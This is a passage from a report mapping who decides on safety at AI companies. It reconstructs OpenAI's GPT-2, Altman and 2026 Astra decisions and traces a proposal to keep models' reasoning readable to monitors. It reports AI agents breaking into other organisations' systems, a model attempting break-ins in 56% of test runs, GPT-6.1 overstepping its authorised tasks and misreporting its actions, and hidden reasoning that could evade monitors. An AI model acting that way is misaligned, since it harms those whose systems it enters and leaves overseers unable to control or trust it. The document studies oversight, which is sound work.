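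|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

In SaferAI's assessment, governance covers decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency. Under decision-making, SaferAI looked for named risk owners, a management committee dedicated to risk, and a protocol for go/no-go decisions. None of these four companies had explicitly designated risk owners or such a committee, but at least two got half marks or more for the protocol.

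Google DeepMind apparently got no credit for a dedicated risk committee, even though Google had named several councils. This may be partly because the company's framework, as the study describes it, relies heavily on discretionary wording. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero.

The totals don't support fine comparisons. Meta beats Google DeepMind by one point, entirely because it scores three points higher on governance; their averages on the other three headings are the same. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, counts broader evidence of safety work and puts Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI's scores also predate two changes at Anthropic. They cover version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and the Trust gained new powers over outside review after that.

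The individual criteria are more helpful than the totals for choosing whom to approach. Advocates can ask a company that has a go/no-go protocol but no risk owners to name one person responsible for, say, biological risks. That request is small and hard to call impractical, since Microsoft has already designated risk owners.

### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. The developer must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it doesn't have to name the people involved. Williams and Freund also mention quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, but those go to state officials.

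A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Bad publicity and attention from the state's lawyers probably deter companies more than the fine does.

As at OpenAI, it matters which document a promise appears in. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The rule that the Trust must approve certain Risk Reports comes from the voluntary policy. An advocate who wants that rule to be enforceable could ask Anthropic to repeat it in the compliance document.

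The European Union's code of practice is more specific about who does what. Under the code, companies should make executives such as a head of research responsible for managing a risk, and have at least one other executive, who doesn't run a core business activity, monitor how the company manages it. The board or one of its committees oversees both roles. Companies must describe this allocation in the framework they give to the EU's AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. The AI Office's staff are therefore worth approaching, because they could know who is responsible for a risk at a laboratory when advocates don't.

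Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the underlying AI Act and show by other means that it does.

Internal use of models remains the largest gap. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that each company set up a team to supervise this use and a separate board to oversee decisions. Anthropic's Risk Reports now cover its riskiest internal models, but largely after the fact.

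### The four companies compared

The table gives the month of the document or share structure behind each main entry. "None published" means the company has not described anyone outside it who can stop a release.

| Company | Final decider | Independent check | Who can remove the decider | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (July 2026) | The Trust can order an outside review; it and the board must approve reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | The board, on which the Trust elects four of seven directors (November 2026) | What happens if the two deciders disagree; what the board's safety committee can stop |
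| Google DeepMind | One or more Google councils (February 2025) | None published | Google's management; above it, Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin control | Which council has the last word, and who sits on it |
| Meta | An unnamed leadership team (February 2025), ultimately Zuckerberg | None published | Zuckerberg can change the team; nobody can durably remove him against his own votes | Who is on the team, and which launches reach Zuckerberg |
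| xAI | Nobody named (August 2025), presumably Musk | None published | SpaceX's board, which Musk's votes control | Who owns each risk, and who approves a release |

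## Past decisions reconstructed from testimony, interviews and reporting

Finding out who actually made a decision requires reconstructing it, as Dahl did in New Haven, because published rules only set out who should decide. The public record is good enough to attempt this for OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, the dismissal and return of Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI's training pauses and shelved release later that year. The record is by far the thinnest for the Anthropic decision.

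### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI developed in 2018, could write long, fairly coherent passages, including invented news stories. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about it and released the smallest version, which had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It held back three larger versions, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, although AI researchers normally shared their models for anyone to download. In May it called this a "staged release", meaning that it would release larger versions gradually and watch how people used them.

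Shevlane reconstructs OpenAI's decision about releasing GPT-2 in his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, told him that almost all release decisions there began with many staff trying out the new system. Some who saw GPT-2's output told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Brexit while sitting in an airport and posted samples for colleagues without picking out the best ones, and more of them became alarmed.

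Cameron and Robin, another member of the policy team, also described a symbolic motive. They wanted researchers to get used to withholding models before it became important to do so. In a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, some OpenAI staff and their co-authors, mostly academics, had already asked whether researchers should delay publishing certain findings. In January 2019, a Google team wrote about a related system and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron recalls concluding that other laboratories were about to start this discussion and that OpenAI should try to frame it first.

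In its announcement, OpenAI gave fear of misuse as the reason for its decision, described the decision as an experiment, and didn't mention Google. An outsider who read only the announcement would have missed Google's effect on the timing, and probably also how much staff influenced the decision by passing samples around.

OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so its leaders and board had the authority to publish or withhold the model. Cameron's account explains how concern spread but doesn't name the person who gave final approval. The most visible influence came from policy staff who, as far as the account shows, had no veto. The academics who worked with them on the 2018 report may also have had influence, since they helped raise the idea of delay a year before OpenAI announced the model.

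Many outside researchers tried to talk OpenAI out of withholding GPT-2. Some argued the model was an ordinary advance and that calling it dangerous was a way of claiming credit. Others said withholding it was futile because a copy would cost only about $25,000 to $50,000 in computing. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model in about two months. They also held back their largest versions, but gave them to researchers who asked by email and criticised OpenAI for not doing the same.

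OpenAI kept to its plan. Shevlane calls the result a partial success, because a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model like the largest GPT-2. His sources are better than most, since he spoke to both critics and staff fairly soon afterwards. But his account of events inside OpenAI comes mainly from people who supported the decision, and a colleague who had argued for full release might remember those months differently.

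### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, by majority vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. The six directors were Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

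On the Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. The same day, staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. It said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 staff signed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

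People commonly conclude from this that staff and investors held the real power, but the board may have had enough power and prepared badly. Much of the evidence for testing these two explanations comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Testimony on liability ended in mid-May 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

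The most useful account of the preparation is Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and he sent it only to those three directors. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear", and he used a form of disappearing email because he worried the memo would leak.

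Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. One complaint concerned whether the model GPT-4 Turbo had to go through a safety review board, and what Altman had told Murati about the view of Jason Kwon, another executive. Sutskever never asked Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to several other people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He called the process "rushed" and the board of directors inexperienced.

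He had also expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. This was a surprising misjudgement for a co-founder who worked with them every day, and it suggests that the directors had no plan for a staff revolt. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had been less than candid about. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found in 2024 that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or notice to key stakeholders.

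The testimony also suggests that some people signed the letter for reasons other than confidence in Altman. Sutskever signed it days after deciding that Altman should go. He said at the trial that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati, who had supplied the evidence against Altman, was worried about the company "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

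The revolt therefore worked partly like a bank run. Once staff expected their colleagues to leave, they had a reason to sign the letter regardless of what they thought of Altman. Microsoft's offer mattered because it let them leave together without looking for work. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Altman's side seems to have organised faster than the board did. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This account is secondhand, but it is consistent with the speed of the reaction.

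Bad preparation probably explains why the revolt was so fast and nearly unanimous, but it doesn't fully explain why the board gave in. Even well-prepared directors would have faced staff who could leave and an investor willing to hire them. In formal models of bargaining, the explanation would be resolve. In a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that letting it be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A board united behind that view could have held out, but Sutskever disagreed with her, and the executives could see that the directors were divided.

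Sutskever says the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", but the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles. He didn't know which side had approached the other.

An advocate who hopes a board will overrule a chief executive should ask whether the board has at least evidence that has been checked, a successor who will stay, and an explanation it can give staff and the main investor on the first day. The 2023 board's first interim chief executive, Murati, lasted only a weekend because she sided with those who wanted Altman back. Her replacement, Emmett Shear, served only until Altman returned.

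The trial also produced evidence about an earlier release, the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch through social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch without any communication with it, Khaleej Times reports. OpenAI thus made its most consequential release without consulting the board, the body with the most formal authority.

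### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew a promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its ability to control them. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic argued that a pause might not make the world safer if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others carried on.

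If Anthropic followed its usual procedure for changing the policy, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the change and the directors approved it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure identifies who had to agree, but not who first wanted the change, who wrote the draft or what the trustees said. An advocate who wanted to restore the pledge would need to know whether its opponents had been executives, researchers or directors.

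Competition is an odd reason to withdraw a promise to pause, because such a promise matters most when competition makes pausing difficult. Anthropic would also have to judge for itself whether it had a significant lead, even though rivals keep their best models secret. But leaving the promise in place when the company's leaders no longer intended to keep it would have misled anyone relying on it. Withdrawing it was therefore more honest, though it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

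Events six months later partly tested the pledge. Axios reported that, after OpenAI announced a training pause in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. By early September, Anthropic had paused some training too. Fortune (2026) links that decision to the summer's incidents of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. It adds that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public and seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety.

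Anthropic's managers were evidently able to pause without a pledge that required it. But they chose the length and scope themselves, and pausing only some kinds of training is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause the old policy described. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the pledge was unnecessary.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and September 2026, for different reasons.

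| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Paused internal access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure that its tests had missed |
| July | Stopped models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet | The attack by its agents on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Slowed the development and release of Astra | Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks |
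| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | The Hugging Face attack and the early evidence on Astra |
| September | Paused training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in safety tests |

None of OpenAI's public explanations of the August pause names the person who ordered it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that "we" temporarily slowed down. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman publicly defended the decision by saying that the company had promised to step in when capabilities began to outpace safety work. He was probably involved in such a major decision, but it is not known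 who proposed it or whether anyone resisted.

The same post identifies who can stop smaller activities, such as a running agent. If automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts on-call safety, security and research staff, who are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This power means they pass Rosenbacke and colleagues' test for formal authority, which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) fails. An advocate concerned about internal use should find out who is on the rota and whether a manager can overrule them.

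Incidents seem to have been the biggest factor in the training pauses. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face attack, so slow deliberation or a public campaign is unlikely to have prompted the decision. Internal pressure may also have contributed. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that there was "a lot of real concern" among researchers, and staff circulated a petition that July. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives only one cause for the September pause, the configuration error that let a research model reach the internet.

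Test results played a larger part in the delay to Astra, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. The White House knew about the delay, but an official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, Axios reported. This account gives no reason to think the government had asked for the delay.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is the hardest to explain. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done. According to a fuller account of Jain's Wall Street Journal interview on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, the model had become less prone to "laziness", meaning giving up when it met an obstacle, but was worse at asking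 permission and at reporting its actions honestly. Jain described balancing these qualities as a trade-off, so someone had to judge how much overstepping to accept.

Outside pressure was unusually strong that month. Altman had just endorsed a call from Anthropic's leaders to slow development, and the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that the company wanted to look cautious.

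But OpenAI's other releases that month make pressure alone an unlikely explanation. It had started releasing GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, after tests in which Astra did much better than the previous model. In one test, the previous model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The week before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, which it said had got worse, it released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. If the company had mainly wanted to appease its critics, it would have had a reason to hold those back too.

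Pressure may still have led OpenAI to apply a stricter release standard, and a company gives up less by shelving an update when its predecessor is only weeks old. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report didn't identify the two evaluations on which the model had done worse. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 would have passed in June.

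The incidents also changed what OpenAI tested for, so tests and incidents weren't separate influences. The company used the July failures to build new evaluations, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It based the break-in test for Astra on the Hugging Face attack. Someone who documents a new kind of failure and gets staff to turn it into a routine test might affect several later releases without lobbying anyone about them.

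Jain also told CNBC that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. That statement does not cover internal use. An advocate who welcomed the decision could ask whether OpenAI's own researchers kept using GPT-6.1.

### Comparison with the official charts

| Decision | Formal authority | Who appears to have moved it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's leaders and board | Policy staff, and colleagues who tried the model | OpenAI delayed the largest version |
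| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Executives, staff and Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the directors left |
| Anthropic's pledge, February 2026 | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unknown | Anthropic removed the pledge |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Management; on-call teams for single runs | Probably safety, security and research staff, after incidents | OpenAI paused, then resumed |
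| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The chief executive or a delegate; the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release | Probably safety staff, through test results | OpenAI shelved the model |

In 2023 a reader of OpenAI's formal rules could have learned who had the power to dismiss the chief executive, but not whether the dismissal would last. The board kept its legal power throughout the crisis and could have refused to reinstate Altman, but the company might soon have lost almost all its staff. A map should therefore record, beside each formal power, whose cooperation the holder needs to make a decision last.

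The 2026 cases leave a different gap, because neither of OpenAI's posts about the delays to Astra mentions the board's safety committee or the SAG. The committee has had authority to delay launches since September 2024, as Peters reported at the time in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. The two bodies may have recommended everything OpenAI did, or managers may have informed them afterwards. OpenAI chose Jain to explain the GPT-6.1 decision, which could mean that Altman had delegated it, but a company would also want its head of safety to deliver that news if Altman had made the decision himself.

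None of these accounts credits an outside safety campaign with changing a chief executive's mind. The outsiders who had some influence were co-authors of a report, a rival laboratory and an investor with jobs to offer. Quiet persuasion is unlikely to appear in such accounts, though, so this is only modest evidence that campaigns don't work.

### Missing records and interested witnesses

The 2023 crisis has by far the best record of the four, mainly because a competitor sued. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI has argued Musk brought the case to undermine a rival of his own AI company, and that his lawyers spent much of their cross-examination attacking Altman's credibility. Both sides asked the questions that would help them win. The most valuable part of the transcript for a stakeholder map is the few pages where OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever how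 the board had prepared, and Sutskever's lawyer objected that the subject was irrelevant and a waste of time.

Undisputed decisions get far less attention than disputed ones, even when they matter as much. OpenAI announced its August pause in a long post. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and disclosed this four days later, in a single sentence of a post about Astra's safeguards. On 1 October it resumed the training it had paused in September, and it disclosed this on 23 October. Whoever approved each restart presumably decided that the new safeguards were good enough, and belongs on the map at least as much as whoever ordered the pause. The approvals of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are just as obscure, because nothing went visibly wrong.

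Most of the witnesses also had something to gain or defend. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, and had founded another AI company. Zilis worked for Musk's company Neuralink. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had led to them losing their board seats, and Altman was defending his reputation. Even if all of them were honest, they could have remembered events in ways that flattered them.

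Agreement between witnesses can mislead too. Sutskever and Murati both described Altman as untruthful, but Murati supplied most of the memo's evidence, so on those points they are close to being one source. Sutskever said that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more weight. Sutskever had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that he hadn't checked his claims. Campbell criticised OpenAI for closing its long-term safety teams but also said that Musk's company probably had a worse approach to safety. Documents from the time are even better evidence, because their writers didn't yet know the outcome. For GPT-6.1, the most useful document would be the SAG's recommendation, with its date and the name of the person who accepted it. OpenAI could publish those details without revealing anything about how the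 model works.

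## Advisers and outside circles: public ties and one proposal followed through OpenAI

The outsiders who affected OpenAI's past decisions already had some connection to the company. Many of these connections leave a public trace, such as an appointment, a co-authored paper, a job move or a board seat. These traces help identify a decision-maker's circles, meaning the groups they consult or whose opinion they value, but rarely show how much the decision-maker listens to them.

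### The circles and the traces they leave

Senior researchers are probably the most important circle for technical decisions, and they are fairly easy to trace because they publish. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta wrote a joint paper on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write down as they work. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were its lead authors, and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. All three later worked on safety at OpenAI, which dismissed them in autumn 2026.

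Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their job histories in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter that October. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their job titles at OpenAI would not have shown these links to a rival, a government body and an outside evaluator.

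Evaluators also have ties to the people above the researchers. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ties can also be financial. Goodfire is one of the four evaluators OpenAI signed agreements with in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire might therefore be a good route for a technical suggestion but a poor one for public criticism of a launch.

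Investors and suppliers mostly talk to a laboratory in private, but they sometimes sign public letters. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter, organised by Microsoft, that defended AI models anyone can download. The 235 companies that signed it included Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI signed later.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had the best-known tie among philanthropic funders. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

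Governments influence AI laboratories through their relationships with them as well as through rules. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord's safety commitments are voluntary, so the government's influence here depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with it.

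Formal advisers are easier to list than to assess, because it is hard to tell from a council's name how often it meets or whether its members see anything before a launch. Korbak and colleagues sent their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three held oversight responsibility for safety.

Peers at rival companies may be the circle that outsiders underrate most. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay proposing an American standards body for AI, modelled on the one that supervises stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that the essay prompted these talks.

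| Circle | Documented tie | Date | What the tie leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | Joint paper by staff of four rival companies | 2025 | Which authors still talk to one another |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI's agreements with four organisations | November 2026 | Whether their findings will change a decision |
| Investors and suppliers | Letter organised by Microsoft and later signed by OpenAI | July 2026 | Whether Microsoft persuaded OpenAI or they already agreed |
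| Philanthropic funders | Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat | 2017 | What Karnofsky changed as a director |
| Governments | White House accord | September 2026 | What companies would have done without it |
| Formal advisers | Mission Advisory Council | October 2026 | What its members see, and when |
| Peers | Talks on a standards body | September 2026 | Whether the talks will produce one |

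### Why a tie does not prove influence

Open Philanthropy's position in 2017 was about as strong as an outside group could hope for. In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times the size of the grant. He may have argued against these decisions, supported them, or won conditions they would otherwise have lacked, and a record of who sat on the board doesn't show which.

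Agreement between a decision-maker and an adviser is also weak evidence of the adviser's influence because companies choose their advisers. A chief executive who already favours caution may appoint cautious people, and their later agreement would then result from that choice rather than from their advice. A company may also appoint a well-known critic to look open to criticism and then ignore them. The press release would look the same in either case.

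Even when influence is real, its direction can be unclear. OpenAI may have signed Microsoft's letter to please an investor, because the letter suited its own interests, or because most of the industry had signed and it didn't want to be the exception.

OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators have at least two possible causes. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and later that month OpenAI signed the White House accord. According to ITPro, OpenAI said when it announced the agreements that they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention Altman's promise. A company might prefer to credit the weaker commitment if it hasn't fully met the stronger one, so OpenAI's explanation doesn't establish whether Anthropic or the White House influenced it more.

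For these reasons, a mapmaker should record a tie as a possible route to someone and leave the influence entry blank until there is better evidence. The best evidence would be a request made before a decision, a contact who passed it on, and a later action that the decision-maker had not been planning. Hassabis's essay comes fairly close, since there is a dated proposal, a report that it started the talks, and no obvious earlier plan. But by mid-September it had led only to talks.

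### A proposal to keep models' reasoning readable

One recent proposal can be traced from an outside researcher to the top of OpenAI. It concerned the chain of thought, the notes that AI models write to themselves while solving hard problems. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computing in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next. Staff can read these notes, or have another model do so, and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. The notes aren't a complete record of what happens inside the model, but they are unusually easy to check.

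Developers would lose some of this if their models did more work before writing anything down. A technique called "recurrent depth" has this effect because it runs the same layers of computation several times in each step. If a model with 100 layers goes through them four times instead of once before writing a word, it does 400 layers of computing in a row before producing anything readable. In a more extreme design, the model would carry its internal state from step to step without turning it into words, so the unreadable stretch could be almost any length. Researchers call such hidden reasoning "neuralese".

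Companies have a commercial reason to move toward recurrent depth, because it can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. A company that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't, so the proposal's supporters wanted an agreement between companies.

Most of the public evidence about how the proposal moved through OpenAI comes from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

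| Date in 2026 | Step | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs | The Journal |
| Not given | Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki | The Journal |
| By August | Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal of their own | The Journal |
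| Not given | Balesni discussed this version with a board member and a senior executive | Balesni |
| Not given | Balesni got permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and sent him a copy without company secrets | Balesni |

The last two steps matter most and have the weakest evidence. The letter supports them and refers to "board members" in the plural, but Balesni co-wrote it, so it isn't an independent source. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the conversations in its public statement. Nobody has named the director or the executive, so a map can record that the proposal probably reached the board, but not whom it reached.

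Greenblatt had no formal authority at OpenAI, and apparently neither did Balesni. But a link in a chat channel put the draft where Pachocki, the chief scientist, could see it, without a meeting or introduction. He may never have opened it, since people miss things in a channel with two dozen members.

Balesni was in a similar position to the chief of staff in the earlier network example. He knew the outside researchers and could write in the right channel, so he was the main known link between Greenblatt's draft and OpenAI's leaders. There may have been other links that the reporters didn't find. Greenblatt was well known at the company, and he later helped METR go through the logs of the Hugging Face attack.

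### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far.

Pachocki called the reporting "confused" and wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, as Hashim notes. But Pachocki didn't deny that OpenAI had used the technique, and some researchers objected to even a small step in that direction because it would make the next one easier. Pachocki himself said he wanted to prevent a race into designs that nobody could monitor.

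Pachocki's remarks are close to what the proposal asked for, but he could easily have held this view before Greenblatt wrote anything. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that reading a model's chain of thought helped it catch misbehaviour in training, and some of its leaders co-wrote the joint paper that year.

OpenAI may also have chosen Astra's design before the proposal existed. By early August it was already testing the model for dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt's draft came that summer, so it could probably affect only later models.

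### Three versions of the request

Supporters of readable reasoning disagree about what to ask companies for, and the choice affects whom to approach.

In the internal version, Balesni asked companies not to pursue designs that stop humans from seeing a model's notes. This would limit a model's architecture, or basic design, so the natural people to ask are the research heads, who choose the design before training starts.

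A participant in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggested a limit based on test results. A company could use a model internally only if staff had tried hard to get it to carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, and had failed. The company could use any design as long as its monitoring remained good enough to catch such sabotage. Safety staff would have more influence under this version because they would run the tests.

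Another participant replied that the test would come too late. By then, the many people who had worked hard on the model would want to ship it and would argue about whether the test was fair. Retraining it with a different design would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial fix. Sabotage tests also cover only misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for, whereas readable notes can reveal something nobody expected.

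The harm might also be hard to see at first. A new design could leave hidden reasoning at about the same level in the first model but make it grow faster in later ones. Noticing this might take several generations of models, and by then the company would have built its other work around the design.

The case for waiting is that people rarely give up a promising technique without evidence that it does damage. One participant expected a design to be easier to remove from the next training run once tests had shown that it made monitoring worse. This is plausible if the damage appears quickly, but the case for acting early seems stronger if it appears slowly, especially since a company loses much less by dropping a design it hasn't yet used.

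Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published on 10 September, asks for something easier to grant. It doesn't ask companies to give up any design. Instead, they would:

- report how much computing their models can do in a row without writing anything readable, with an outside check on the figures;
- share evidence on how well monitors can follow the models' reasoning, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own tests;
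- publish a policy on how they trade performance against readability.

The reports would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that never leave the company. Including prototypes matters because a company can drop one much more easily than a finished product. Redwood suggests repeating the reviews about every six months. It isn't clear how closely this document follows the draft that Balesni posted.

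Even disclosure is difficult, because a model's design is among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. When Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-like access, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks, according to the Hindustan Times report. METR could therefore work inside Anthropic for months without learning the design details that the readable-reasoning proposal concerns. To get around this, Redwood proposes that an outside checker interview employees and give them a way to report false claims, without ever seeing the design itself.

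This version needs support from people who are mostly not needed for the other two. Legal and security staff would have to agree on what the company can reveal, and someone senior would have to accept giving rivals a hint about its research.

### The dismissals and the letter

A few weeks after the report on Astra, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal had been set to disappear. About a week later, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed all three.

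In their letter, published on 8 October, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise on outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outside groups. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with those groups.

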